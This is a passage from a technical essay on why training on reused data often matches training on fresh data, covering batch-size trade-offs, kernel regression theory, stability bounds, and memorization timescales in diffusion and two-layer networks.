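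$$\Delta L(B) = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}$$

where $\Delta L_{\max}$ is the improvement from an exact gradient and $B_{\text{noise}}$ measures how much gradients vary between samples relative to their average. If $B_{\text{noise}}$ stays roughly constant, reaching a given loss takes a number of steps proportional to $1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B$. Multiplying by $B$ gives the number of samples, which is proportional to $B + B_{\text{noise}}$. *Two Clocks* (2026) derives the same expression in a study of reinforcement learning.

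When $B$ is much smaller than $B_{\text{noise}}$, progress depends on the number of samples processed, almost regardless of batch size. When $B$ is much larger, progress depends on the number of steps, again almost regardless of batch size. The transition occurs at the critical batch size, where a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of samples.

For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, McCandlish and colleagues measured a critical batch size of about 300 early in training and 900 on average. If the value for the deep bootstrap runs was similar, their batches of 128 were below it. With a critical size of 900, doubling the batch to 256 and adjusting the learning rate would cut the number of steps needed by about 44% and raise the number of samples needed by only about 12%, so samples would be the better measure of progress. This estimate is rough because the deep bootstrap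 runs used a different network and different images.

The two lines of research disagree mainly because they treat the learning rate differently. Vyas and colleagues kept it fixed, so a larger batch made each step more accurate but not larger. McCandlish and colleagues chose the best rate for each batch size, so the steps also grew with the batch. In the quadratic example, the average position after $t$ small steps depends almost entirely on $\eta t$, the learning rate times the number of steps. This product is proportional to the number of steps if the learning rate is fixed, and to the number of samples if the learning rate rises in proportion to the batch size.

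A result in *Seesaw* (2025) fits this explanation. The paper compares two ways of training a linear regression in phases, with the same number of samples per phase. One doubles the batch size after each phase and keeps the learning rate fixed, while the other halves the learning rate and keeps the batch size fixed. The first takes fewer steps in each successive phase, but $\eta t$ is the same for both in every phase. The paper proves that their excess losses stay within a constant factor of each other.

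Language models usually train with Adam, for which the best learning rate grows more slowly than the batch size, so the simple product no longer applies. Even so, samples are often the better measure. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports on models trained on 10.4 billion tokens with batches from 256,000 to 1 million tokens, so the number of steps fell from roughly 40,000 to 10,000 as the batch size grew. With the learning rate tuned for each batch size, the best losses differed by less than 0.001.

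The critical batch size also changes during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training from saved snapshots of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using several batch sizes. They looked for the largest batch that did not worsen the loss after 2 billion more tokens. This critical size was near zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents. When they increased the batch size during training to follow this pattern, the smaller model reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps. Because almost any batch is above the critical size at the very beginning, the timing of a network's earliest changes may depend more on steps than on samples.

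Merrill and colleagues also found that $B_{\text{simple}}$, the common shortcut for estimating $B_{\text{noise}}$, underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. The CIFAR-10 figures above come from full training runs at many batch sizes, so they don't depend on that shortcut.

The trade-off between steps and samples also varies across projects. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* that the critical batch size grows when a language model trains on more data but hardly changes when the model becomes larger. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a scaling law that treats steps and batch size separately.

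When training data is repeated, the batch size can affect the final result as well as the speed. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained language models repeatedly on the same billion tokens, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best validation loss was 2.977 with batches of 64 sequences and 3.124 with batches of 512. The larger batches eventually gave a lower training loss but a worse validation loss, which suggests that they allowed more overfitting. Batches of 16 were also worse than batches of 64. No single conversion from steps to samples can describe these runs, because their best validation losses differ with batch size.

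The deep bootstrap experiments support a narrower claim than "time tracks sample count", because the match holds at a fixed batch size $B$ and fixed learning rates. Even then, $t$ steps correspond to $Bt$ fresh samples used once each. A network trained on those $Bt$ samples until it fitted them all could do considerably better.

### Equal error does not mean equal networks

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the two networks only on test measures, and they state that the networks are not close in all respects. For example, the weights keep growing in the offline run but generally do not in the online run. Comparing weights directly is also difficult because swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. Vyas and colleagues give such symmetries as one reason a simple version of the golden path does not hold for weights, even among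 online runs.

Networks with equal or nearly equal test error can also compute quite different functions. If one network is wrong on 12% of test images and another on 10%, they could disagree on as few as 2% of the images or as many as 22%. In the noisy-label example, the two networks have the same soft-error but give different top-ranked labels on 20% of the images.

Even repeating the same training procedure does not give the same function. Nakkiran and Bansal trained pairs of identical networks on separate parts of a dataset and found that the two agreed with each other about as often as each agreed with the correct label. Two networks that are each wrong on 12% of images would then disagree on about 12% of them. Independent mistakes would make them disagree on about 22%, so the networks share some mistakes but far from all.

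A fair test of whether offline and online runs learn the same function would compare how much their predictions differ with how much the predictions of two online runs differ. Vyas and colleagues used such a baseline, but only to compare online runs with one another. They also note that the golden path does not generally hold offline, so their results don't show that an offline network makes the same predictions as an online one before saturation.

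Two networks could even give the same answers for different reasons. One might recognize a horse by its shape and the other by the grass around it, and they would agree on every test photograph of a horse in a field. Neither the deep bootstrap experiments nor those on the golden path examined what the hidden layers compute, so we would need separate measurements to learn whether the two runs develop the same internal structure, or do so in the same order.

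## Why can reused data act like fresh data? The case of kernel regression

The experiments show that offline and online runs often agree, but not why. *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods* (Ghosh, Mei and Yu, 2021) proves a version of the finding for kernel regression, a method simple enough that both runs can be solved exactly. In this setting, the two runs have nearly the same test error and predictions.

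### Kernel regression and very wide networks

A kernel is a function $H(x, x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input by adding up its similarities to the training inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i H(x, x_i)$$

Training adjusts the weights $a_i$ but not the kernel. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) describes the same method as using the kernel to turn each input into a very long list of fixed features, then fitting a linear function of those features.

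Neural networks usually change their features as they train, but very wide ones, suitably scaled, hardly do. They have so many parameters that each needs to move only slightly, so the output is almost a linear function of the parameter changes. Training such a network with a squared loss amounts to kernel regression with the "neural tangent kernel":

$$H(x, x') = \langle \nabla_w f(x; w_0), \nabla_w f(x'; w_0) \rangle$$

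Here $w_0$ stands for the starting parameters. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if the same small parameter changes affect their outputs in the same way.

In the main theorem, inputs have $d$ coordinates and come uniformly from a sphere. Each label is a target function $f^*(x)$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and error means the average squared difference between prediction and label. Both runs start with a prediction of zero everywhere and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. Training time $t$ therefore means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The online run follows the population loss:

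$$\frac{d}{dt} f_t^{\text{on}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[H(x, z)\,(f^*(z) - f_t^{\text{on}}(z))\right]$$

The offline run follows the empirical loss on $n$ samples:

$$\frac{d}{dt} f_t^{\text{off}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(x, x_i)\,(y_i - f_t^{\text{off}}(x_i))$$

In both equations, the prediction at $x$ changes in response to the remaining errors at other inputs, and errors at inputs similar to $x$ have more effect. The online run averages over every possible input, while the offline run averages over the same $n$ inputs throughout training. Reused data can act like fresh data as long as these two averages have nearly the same effect on predictions.

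### How long each part of the target takes

Every kernel has a set of eigenfunctions, which are patterns that the online run learns independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ that sets its speed. If the target contains the $k$th pattern with coefficient $c_k$, a fraction $e^{-\lambda_k t}$ of it remains unlearned at time $t$, so

$$\text{Test}(f_t^{\text{on}}) = \sigma^2 + \sum_k c_k^2\, e^{-2\lambda_k t}$$

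The theorem covers dot-product kernels, which on a sphere depend only on the angle between two inputs. Their eigenfunctions are polynomials in the coordinates, and those of the same degree share an eigenvalue. With $d = 400$ there are 400 independent linear eigenfunctions, 80,199 quadratic ones and about 10.7 million cubic ones. The number of eigenfunctions of degree $k$ grows like $d^k$. The eigenvalues add up to a fixed total, so each eigenfunction of degree $k$ has an eigenvalue of order $d^{-k}$ and takes time of order $d^k$ to learn.

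For large $d$, these times are far apart. With $d = 400$, they are of order 400 for the linear part, 160,000 for the quadratic part and 64 million for the cubic part. The online run therefore learns in steps, with long periods when it has learned the part of one degree and barely started on the next.

### The scarcer of time and data

The offline run has the same waits, but it is also limited by its data, because 8,000 samples are too few to separate 80,199 quadratic patterns, no matter how long training lasts.

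To state the theorem, suppose that $t$ lies between $d^j$ and $d^{j+1}$ and that $n$ lies between $d^s$ and $d^{s+1}$, where $j$ and $s$ are whole numbers. Neither $t$ nor $n$ may be close to the ends of its range. Write $\|f^*_{>k}\|^2$ for the average square of the part of the target above degree $k$. As $d$ grows, the test errors approach

$$\text{Test}(f_t^{\text{on}}) \to \|f^*_{>j}\|^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad \text{Test}(f_t^{\text{off}}) \to \|f^*_{>\min(j,s)}\|^2 + \sigma^2$$

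The offline run's training error approaches $\|f^*_{>j}\|^2 + \sigma^2$ while $t$ is much smaller than $n$, and approaches zero once $t$ is much larger than $n$.

So the online run has learned the target up to degree $j$, and the offline run has learned it up to the smaller of $j$ and $s$. For example, if $n = d^{2.5}$, then $s = 2$. At $t = d^{1.5}$, the offline run has learned only the constant and linear parts, and more data would not help because the run has not trained long enough to learn the quadratic part. By $t = d^{3.5}$ it has learned the quadratic part too, but it has too few samples to learn the cubic part, however long it trains.

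This law is the most precise statement of how training time corresponds to sample count, but the two match only as powers of $d$. A time of 8,000 doesn't correspond to exactly 8,000 samples, because multiplying the kernel by two would double the speed of learning without changing how much can be learned from the data.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that each run's predictions on new inputs approach the part of the target that the run has learned. When $j$ is no larger than $s$, that part is the same for both runs, so the two learned functions are close. For neural networks, test error alone can't show that the functions are close.

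### Why memorizing does so little harm

The proof splits the kernel into a low-degree part and a high-degree part, which behave very differently on a finite dataset.

In the low-degree part, samples far outnumber patterns. Averages over the training set are therefore close to averages over all inputs, and the offline run learns each pattern at almost the same rate as the online run. Reused data can act like fresh data here because the old samples already give good estimates of these averages, and fresh samples would only improve them.

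In the high-degree part, there are far more patterns than samples, and almost no two training inputs are similar. The cosine between two random directions in 400 dimensions is typically about 0.05 in absolute value. A quadratic measure of similarity squares this to 0.0025, while an input's similarity to itself is 1. The high-degree similarities among training inputs therefore form a matrix close to $\kappa$ times the identity, where $\kappa$ is the sum of the kernel's high-degree eigenvalues.

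This lets the offline run correct its error at one training input while leaving its predictions almost everywhere else unchanged. In effect, it adds a narrow spike at each training input, and a new input almost never falls on one. The spikes grow at rate $\kappa/n$, so the run fits all its labels, including the noise, once $t$ is well above $n/\kappa$. For the low-degree part, the same term acts like ridge regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights, even though no penalty was explicitly added.

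The theorem explains how training error can fall to zero without changing test error, but it doesn't describe every network. When labeling new images, Nakkiran and Bansal's classifiers reproduced the noise in their training labels, whereas a kernel method in the theorem's setting would memorize the wrong labels without repeating them on new inputs. The kernel result is therefore more useful for explaining why reused and fresh data give similar results with clean labels than why they give different results with noisy ones.

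### The three periods in a worked example

One of the simulations uses $d = 400$, $n = 400^{1.5} = 8{,}000$, no label noise, and a quadratic target that depends on only one coordinate:

$$f^*(x) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{x_1^2 - 1}{\sqrt{8}}$$

The average squares of the constant, linear and quadratic parts are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both runs predict zero everywhere before training, so their initial error is the sum of these, 1. Learning the constant part reduces the error to 0.75, and then learning the linear part reduces it to 0.25. Since 8,000 lies between 400 and 160,000, $s$ is 1 and the offline run can learn only these two parts. The online run eventually learns the quadratic part too, and its error reaches zero.

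| Training time, by order of magnitude | Offline training error | Offline test error | Online test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 1 and 400 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Between 400 and 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Between 8,000 and 160,000 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Beyond 160,000 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Training passes through three periods. Until a time of about 8,000, all three errors fall together. Then the training error drops to zero while the two test errors stay equal at 0.25. After about 160,000, only the online run improves.

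The theorem predicts these levels for very large $d$ and does not determine constant factors. The simulated kernel corresponds to a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Its eigenvalues imply time constants of about 1,600 for the linear part, 88,000 for memorizing the training set and 1 million for the quadratic part. These stages come later than in the table, but in the same order. The simulated curves slope down between levels instead of dropping sharply, and the steps become sharper as $d$ rises from 50 to 400.

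The length of the middle period depends on the target as well as the data. In a second simulation, Ghosh and colleagues replaced the quadratic part with a cubic part of the same size. The online run then made no further progress until a time of order $d^3$ instead of $d^2$. The two test errors agreed for much longer because of this delay, not because the offline run did any better.

They also checked the result with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They trained networks with 400,000 hidden units on batches of 50, keeping the first layer random and fixed. The curves had the same overall shape as those from gradient flow.

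The theorem doesn't fully match the image experiments. While the kernel's training error is falling below its test error, the two runs agree because neither is learning anything that would help on new inputs. The image classifiers of Nakkiran and colleagues kept improving on test images even when their training error was already well below their test error. The theorem proves that the two runs can agree while all errors fall and that they can agree during memorization, but only when these happen separately, and in real networks they overlap.

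### Stability bounds and the first period

Older theory also connects training time with sample size. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, bounded the gap between training loss and population loss by asking how much the final model would change if one training sample were different.

Imagine two training sets of size $n$ that differ in one sample, and two runs that pick samples in the same order, one at a time. At most steps both runs use the same sample. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and the steps are small enough, such a step never pushes the two models further apart. With probability $1/n$ a step uses the sample that differs, and it can then push them apart by at most $2\alpha_t L$, where $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the largest possible size of a gradient. Adding up $T$ steps gives an expected distance of at most $\frac{2L}{n}\sum_t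 \alpha_t$. Since the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance,

$$\text{expected gap} \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t$$

The sum of the learning rates is the training time $t$ of gradient flow, so the bound grows like $t/n$. It is therefore useful while $t$ is much smaller than $n$, which is the first of the three periods. With 8,000 samples, a learning rate of 0.1, $L = 1$ and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.2 after one epoch. After five epochs it is 1, which is uninformative because two such losses can't differ by more than 1.

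A sharper version of the bound could not explain the middle period either. By then the gap between training and test error is large, so any correct upper bound on it must also be large. The gap between the two runs, however, stays small. Nakkiran and colleagues give the same reason for why stability bounds can't tightly bound the bootstrap gap.

Hardt and colleagues also proved a bound for losses that are not convex, as in neural networks. It allows somewhat more than $n$ steps, but the learning rate at step $t$ must be at most $c/t$ for some constant $c$. Even at that maximum, the learning rates over a million steps sum to only about $14c$, so the extra steps add very little training time in the sense used here.

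### A kernel that trains more slowly and generalizes better

Hardt and colleagues concluded from their bounds that practitioners might benefit from designing models that reach a low training error as quickly as possible. Ghosh and colleagues constructed an example in which the slower of two methods generalizes better.

Suppose the target doesn't change when the input's coordinates shift in a circle, with each moving up one place and the first moving to the end. Averaging a kernel over all $d$ shifts builds this symmetry into it. On such targets, the online run learns each degree at the same time as before. The offline run behaves as if it had $d$ times as many samples. It takes about $d$ times as long to fit its training set, and it can learn one more degree before the number of samples limits it.

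The simulated target has linear, quadratic and cubic parts of equal size, so each accounts for a third of the initial error of 1. With 8,000 samples, the ordinary kernel can learn only the linear part, so its predicted final test error is 2/3. The symmetric kernel behaves as if it had 3.2 million samples and learns the quadratic part as well, so its predicted final test error is 1/3. In simulations with both gradient flow and stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary kernel fit its training set sooner and did worse on new inputs, as predicted.

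The comparison of the two kernels' speeds is fair because their largest eigenvalues are of the same order. Rescaling a kernel can make gradient flow faster, but in practice the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix limits how large a step gradient descent can take without becoming unstable.

The symmetric kernel also models data augmentation exactly. At every point in training, it gives the same predictions as the ordinary kernel trained on all $d$ shifted copies of every sample. So for targets with this symmetry, shifted copies are asymptotically as useful as independent samples. This fits the image experiments, where augmentation had the same main effect as more data.

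The two kernels are equally good online learners, but one generalizes much better, so the slogan "good online learners are good offline generalizers" is incomplete. The kernel that generalizes better also fits its training set more slowly. This contradicts the advice to minimize the time it takes to fit the training set, but it is consistent with Sedghi and Nakkiran's fuller account.

### How far the kernel case carries over

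Even within the theorem's setting, the middle period can disappear. If $n$ is close to an integer power of $d$, such as $d^2$, the offline run memorizes its data at about the time the online run learns its next degree, so the test errors separate as soon as the training error reaches zero. If the target has no part above degree $s$, both runs learn all of it in the first period. The third period disappears if the kernel cannot represent what remains of the target, because the online run stops improving too.

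Real images don't lie uniformly on a sphere. They vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others. Karkada and colleagues measured the eigenfunctions of common kernels on several image datasets, including CIFAR-5m, and found that they are still close to polynomials. The eigenvalues, however, depend on the variance of the data as well as the degree:

$$\lambda \approx c_k \prod_i \gamma_i^{\alpha_i}$$

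Here $\gamma_i$ is the variance in direction $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the power to which the polynomial raises that direction, and $c_k$ depends on the kernel and the total degree $k$. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and another has variance 0.01. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are equal, the kernel learns a quadratic pattern in the first direction a hundred times faster than a linear pattern in the second. The times at which the kernel learns different degrees then overlap, and the learning curve may become smooth instead of stepped. This might be why image classifiers memorize and improve at the same time. The theorem doesn't cover that case, though, because it requires clear gaps between groups of eigenvalues.

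Test error may also rise after the offline run has learned what it can. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) finds that test loss is lowest before training converges when the kernel's eigenvalues fall off as a power law, as they often do on real data.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, solved another case that the theorem leaves out, in which $n$ grows in proportion to $d$. Some of the training labels are random and the rest follow a linear rule. Whether test error eventually rises depends on the balance between the kernel's linear part, which learns the rule, and its higher-degree part, which memorizes. For one kernel, training until it fits every label is best when at most about 26% of the labels are random. Above that, memorizing noise does more harm than in the theorem's setting, though stopping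 early lowers test error by only a few tenths of a percentage point in the cases they plot.

The online run in the theorem is also idealized, because it follows the exact gradient of the population loss instead of an estimate from a few new samples. *Learning Curves of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Kernel Regression* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies the realistic version for the same family of kernels, using one new sample per step. When the target is smooth enough, the error is approximately the error of gradient descent on the population loss plus a term for sampling noise, and lowering the learning rate during training keeps that term small.

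They also proved that, when $n$ grows as a power of $d$, a single pass with a suitable schedule is essentially as good as any method can be in the worst case, including methods that reuse data. In the setting of the kernel theorem, an online run with one sample per step and a learning rate a little below 1 reaches time $t$ after slightly more than $t$ samples, and the offline run has learned all it can before $t$ reaches $n$. A well-tuned single pass over the same data would therefore have learned about as much as repeated passes, which mainly make up for small steps and large batches. The theorem explains why reusing data does no harm, but it gives little reason to think that reuse adds much.

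The theorem also assumes a squared loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, test error can keep falling after the classifier labels every training image correctly.

The most serious limitation is that a kernel's features are fixed. The networks in the deep bootstrap experiments learn their features, and kernel theory can't describe how reusing data affects that process. Some evidence suggests that the order of learning carries over to such networks. Karkada and colleagues trained MLPs that learn features on CIFAR-5m, and these learned polynomials in the order that the kernel eigenvalues predict. This result concerns the order in which one network learns different patterns, and doesn't show that an offline network trained on repeated data would learn the same features as an online network trained on fresh data.

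## What sets the moment when the two runs part?

The offline and online runs can differ only after the first epoch, when the offline run starts repeating samples. Each repeat has only a small effect, and the runs visibly diverge once these effects add up enough to change predictions on new data.

### What changes when a sample returns

Take a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}(y - w \cdot x)^2$, and write $\Delta = y - w \cdot x$ for its error on one sample. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta \Delta x$ to $w$, so the error on the same sample becomes

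$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta \|x\|^2)\,\Delta$$

On another input $x'$, the prediction changes by $\eta \Delta\, x \cdot x'$, which is close to zero if $x$ and $x'$ are nearly orthogonal. If $\eta\|x\|^2$ is 0.1, the step cuts the error on the old sample by 10% and hardly changes the error on most new ones. When the old sample is used again, its error therefore understates the model's error on new samples, and the sample's gradient is no longer an unbiased estimate of the population gradient.

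Repetition also stops sampling errors from cancelling. The gradient summed over one epoch differs from its expected value over the whole distribution by a random error $e$. With ten epochs' worth of fresh data, the ten errors are independent, so their sum has 10 times the variance of $e$. With ten passes over the same data, the error is nearly the same each time if the parameters have not moved far, so the sum is roughly $10e$, which has 100 times the variance of $e$.

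Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, derived equations for both effects in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices. They used dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that describes a very large random system through one typical component, which has random inputs and a memory of its own past. They let the number of samples $n$, the width and the input dimension $d$ grow in proportion. When every step uses all $n$ samples, the error on a typical training sample at step $t$ is

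$$\Delta(t) = u(t) + \frac{d}{n}\sum_{t' < t} R(t, t')\,\Delta(t') + \text{label noise}$$

Here $u(t)$ behaves like the error on a new sample. The response $R(t,t')$ measures how much a small change to the model at step $t'$ still affects it at step $t$. The sum is the remaining effect of earlier training on the same sample, which makes training errors smaller than test errors. The sum grows slowly because each step adds one term, and the factor $d/n$ keeps the terms small when data are plentiful.

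In an online run, the sum is absent and the noise in each step is independent of the noise in earlier steps. Small batches still slow the run, but as long as training is stable, more steps can remove any error they leave.

These equations compare online training with full-batch training, whereas the deep bootstrap experiments used the same batch size in both runs. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) analyzes small batches that return in the same order every epoch. In its equations, the memory links only repeated uses of the same batch, so its effect builds up from one epoch to the next. That model has fixed features, but *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* extends the full-batch equations to a model that changes its features, so the analysis of reused data is not restricted to kernels.

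### When the memory becomes important

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, give the clearest account of how long this takes. They studied a linear model on random features, which learns each pattern in the target at a speed set by an eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, as in kernel regression. If the model is very large, limited data change these speeds through one factor:

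$$R_1(\omega) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \frac{\lambda_k R_1(\omega)}{i\omega + \lambda_k R_1(\omega)}$$

The frequency $\omega$ is roughly one over the training time, so high frequencies describe early training and low frequencies describe late training. A term in the sum is near zero if $\lambda_k$ is much smaller than $\omega$, which means that the model has barely started on that pattern. It is near one if the model has already learned the pattern. The sum therefore roughly counts the learned patterns:

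$$R_1 \approx 1 - \frac{\text{patterns learned so far}}{n}$$

With 10,000 samples and 100 learned patterns, the correction is about 1%, and the offline run nearly matches a run with unlimited data. The approximation becomes inaccurate as the number of learned patterns approaches the number of samples, $n$.

If the eigenvalues fall as $k^{-b}$, with $b$ above 1, the model has learned about $t^{1/b}$ patterns by time $t$. It therefore runs short of data at a time of order $n^b$, where $n$ is the dataset size. Doubling the dataset multiplies that time by $2^b$, or about 2.8 when $b$ is 1.5. In real language models, the time seems closer to proportional to dataset size. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, validation loss reached its lowest point after about 9 to 14 epochs for datasets of 10 to 100 million tokens.

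Limited data can make the offline curve level off, but the dataset alone doesn't determine when test loss starts to rise. Yang and colleagues analysed noiseless training with as many parameters as samples. After a time of order $n^b$, a single model's test loss grows like $\sqrt{t}$. This growth comes entirely from differences between the predictions of models with different random features, while the error they share from training on the same dataset stays bounded. Averaging the predictions of several models therefore reduces the rise and usually makes longer training worthwhile.

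### Learning and memorizing in diffusion models

Diffusion models provide the strongest recent evidence on timing. Because they generate images, researchers can check directly whether a model has started to reproduce its training data.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on sets of 128 to 32,768 celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 32 by 32 greyscale pixels. They used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it again, in three widths with about 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and measured their quality by Fréchet inception distance. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

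For the middle width, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared after about $300n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of training images. With 4,000 images that is 1.2 million steps, so the model generates good new images for about 1.1 million steps before copies appear. By these round figures, this period disappears at about 330 images.

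The time to good images and the time to copying were both inversely proportional to network width, so the dataset size at which the two times coincide stayed about the same. This was tested only over a sixteenfold range of parameter counts.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportionality in larger models. They trained networks with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Training and validation losses fell together and then separated, at a time roughly proportional to $n$. A model trained on 16,384 images until that point produced no copies of them and had its best Fréchet inception distance, 5.4. They found the same relationship for a text model with 165 million parameters trained on 64 to 1,024 passages, and for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which they trained further on a small dataset.

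### Why more data delays memorization

Both groups tested and rejected the explanation that a model memorizes an image after seeing it a certain number of times. That explanation would fit a number of steps proportional to $n$, which is a fixed number of epochs when the batch size is fixed.

Bonnaire and colleagues used every image in every step, so after a given number of steps, each model had seen each of its images equally often. Models with more data still memorized later. Favero and colleagues found that models began memorizing after nearly the same number of steps with small batches as with full batches. The model above that starts copying after 1.2 million steps, with 4,000 images and batches of 512, has by then processed each image about 154,000 times. If the number of steps stayed the same with full batches, it would have processed each image 1.2 million times.

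The explanation is that each sample contributes little to the average gradient. A diffusion model learns the score, the direction from a noisy image towards more probable ones. If the model fits its training set perfectly, the score it learns points towards individual training images at low noise. The model learns the local correction towards each image from that image alone, which makes up $1/n$ of the loss, so the correction grows at a rate proportional to $1/n$. The spikes that let kernel regression memorize its labels grow at the same kind of rate. The model learns the general shape of the score from all the images together, so how fast it does so doesn't depend on $n$.

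For kernel methods, Favero and colleagues calculated that fitting the local corrections takes time of at least order $n/\sigma^{\nu}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\nu$ depends on how smooth the kernel is at short distances. This is only a lower bound, but simulated networks with one hidden layer followed the predicted scaling, including those that learned their features.

Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a network with $p$ hidden units, a frozen random first layer and Gaussian data in $d$ dimensions. The learning speeds are proportional to the eigenvalues of a matrix of features. When $p$ is much larger than $n$ and $n$ is much larger than $d$, the eigenvalues that affect the losses fall into two separate groups. About $d$ of them are of order $p/d$, and they govern learning of the true score, which takes a time of order 1. Another $n$ or so govern memorization. If $\lambda_{\min}$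 is the smallest of these, then

$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \sim \frac{p/d}{\Delta\,\lambda_{\min}}, \qquad \lambda_{\min} \approx v^2\,\frac{p}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau_{\text{mem}} \sim \frac{n}{d\,\Delta\, v^2}$$

where $\Delta$ and $v$ depend on the noise level and the activation function but not on $n$. The model is much simpler than a U-Net, but it explains why a network with far more parameters than samples can still take a long time to memorize them. Once $n$ exceeds $p$, the network can no longer represent the memorized solution at all, and stopping early matters much less.

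### Two models with no images in common

Besides comparing losses, Favero and colleagues compared what two models had learned. They trained one on 2,048 CelebA portraits and the other on 2,048 different ones, then had both generate images from the same random noise. Before memorization began, the two models produced nearly identical images. Once it began, their images grew less alike, and each model's images came to resemble its own training set.

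This is better evidence than equal test error, because two quite different functions can have the same test error. If two models with no training images in common generate the same faces from the same noise, those faces can't depend much on which portraits either model saw. A model trained on fresh portraits would then probably generate much the same faces after the same number of steps. Neither group trained such a model, so the comparison with an online run is an inference.

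The two runs can also agree before the models have finished learning. In another experiment, Favero and colleagues generated training strings from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. Learning every rule of one version took about 4,096 training strings. A model trained on 16,384 strings produced valid new strings before it began copying its training data, while a model trained on 256 produced valid strings only by copying. Memorization began at a time proportional to $n$ in both cases, which for the smaller set was before the model could learn the grammar.

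The results may not transfer directly to classifiers. Diffusion training adds new random noise each time it uses an image, which works somewhat like data augmentation and may be one reason the networks tolerated so many passes. Also, a classifier can fit all its training labels and still do well on new images, whereas a diffusion model that reaches the minimum of its training loss can only reproduce its training images.

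### Separate timescales in two-layer networks

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied a supervised problem in which the network has to learn its features. The network has $m$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\, \sigma(w_i \cdot x)$$

The inputs are $d$-dimensional Gaussian vectors. Each label is a function of the input's component along one hidden direction, plus noise, so the network predicts well if it finds that direction. Training adjusts both layers by gradient flow on a squared loss. The analysis takes $n$ and $d$ to infinity together and then makes $m$ large, keeping $n/(md)$ fixed.

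The network can fit noise only if its second-layer weights are large. If the typical size of $a_i$ is $a$, the network's capacity to fit random labels is at most of order $a\sqrt{d/n}$. With $n$ proportional to $md$, this bound stays small until $a$ reaches order $\sqrt{m}$. How long overfitting takes therefore depends on the initial value of $a$.

| Initial second-layer weights | What the network learns, and when | When it fits the noise |
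|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | The hidden direction, at times of order 1 | Times of order $m$ or later |
| Order $\sqrt{m}$, above a threshold | Only the best linear approximation, at times of order $1/m$ | Times of order 1 |
| Order $\sqrt{m}$, below the threshold | Only the best linear approximation, at times of order $1/m$ | Partly at order 1, completely at order $m$ |

With small initial weights, training and test error fall together while the network finds the hidden direction. In the simplest case, test error reaches the lowest value that the noise allows. The gap between the two errors stays small until times of order $m$, when the second-layer weights become large, training error falls to zero and test error rises. The offline run also loses the alignment with the hidden direction that it had learned, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning". Starting with large weights removes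 most of the separation between these two stages, because the network can fit noise before it has found the direction.

These timescales come from mean-field equations that replace the network's errors with Gaussian random functions. Simulations of real two-layer networks matched the equations well. The rigorous result is weaker. For small initial weights, the gap between test and training error is at most a constant times $(1+t)^2/\sqrt{m}$, which guarantees a small gap only for times well below $m^{1/4}$. For a network with 10,000 units, $m^{1/4}$ is 10, while the mean-field equations predict overfitting at times of order 10,000.

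Larger networks overfit later in this analysis but memorized earlier in the diffusion experiments, because the two studies hold different things fixed. Bonnaire and colleagues widened the network without adding data, whereas here a network with twice as many units also has twice as many samples, if $d$ is unchanged. The overfitting time divided by the learning time then grows in proportion to $m$, and so also to $n$, which agrees with the diffusion experiments. But the theory can't show what would happen if only $n$ doubled.

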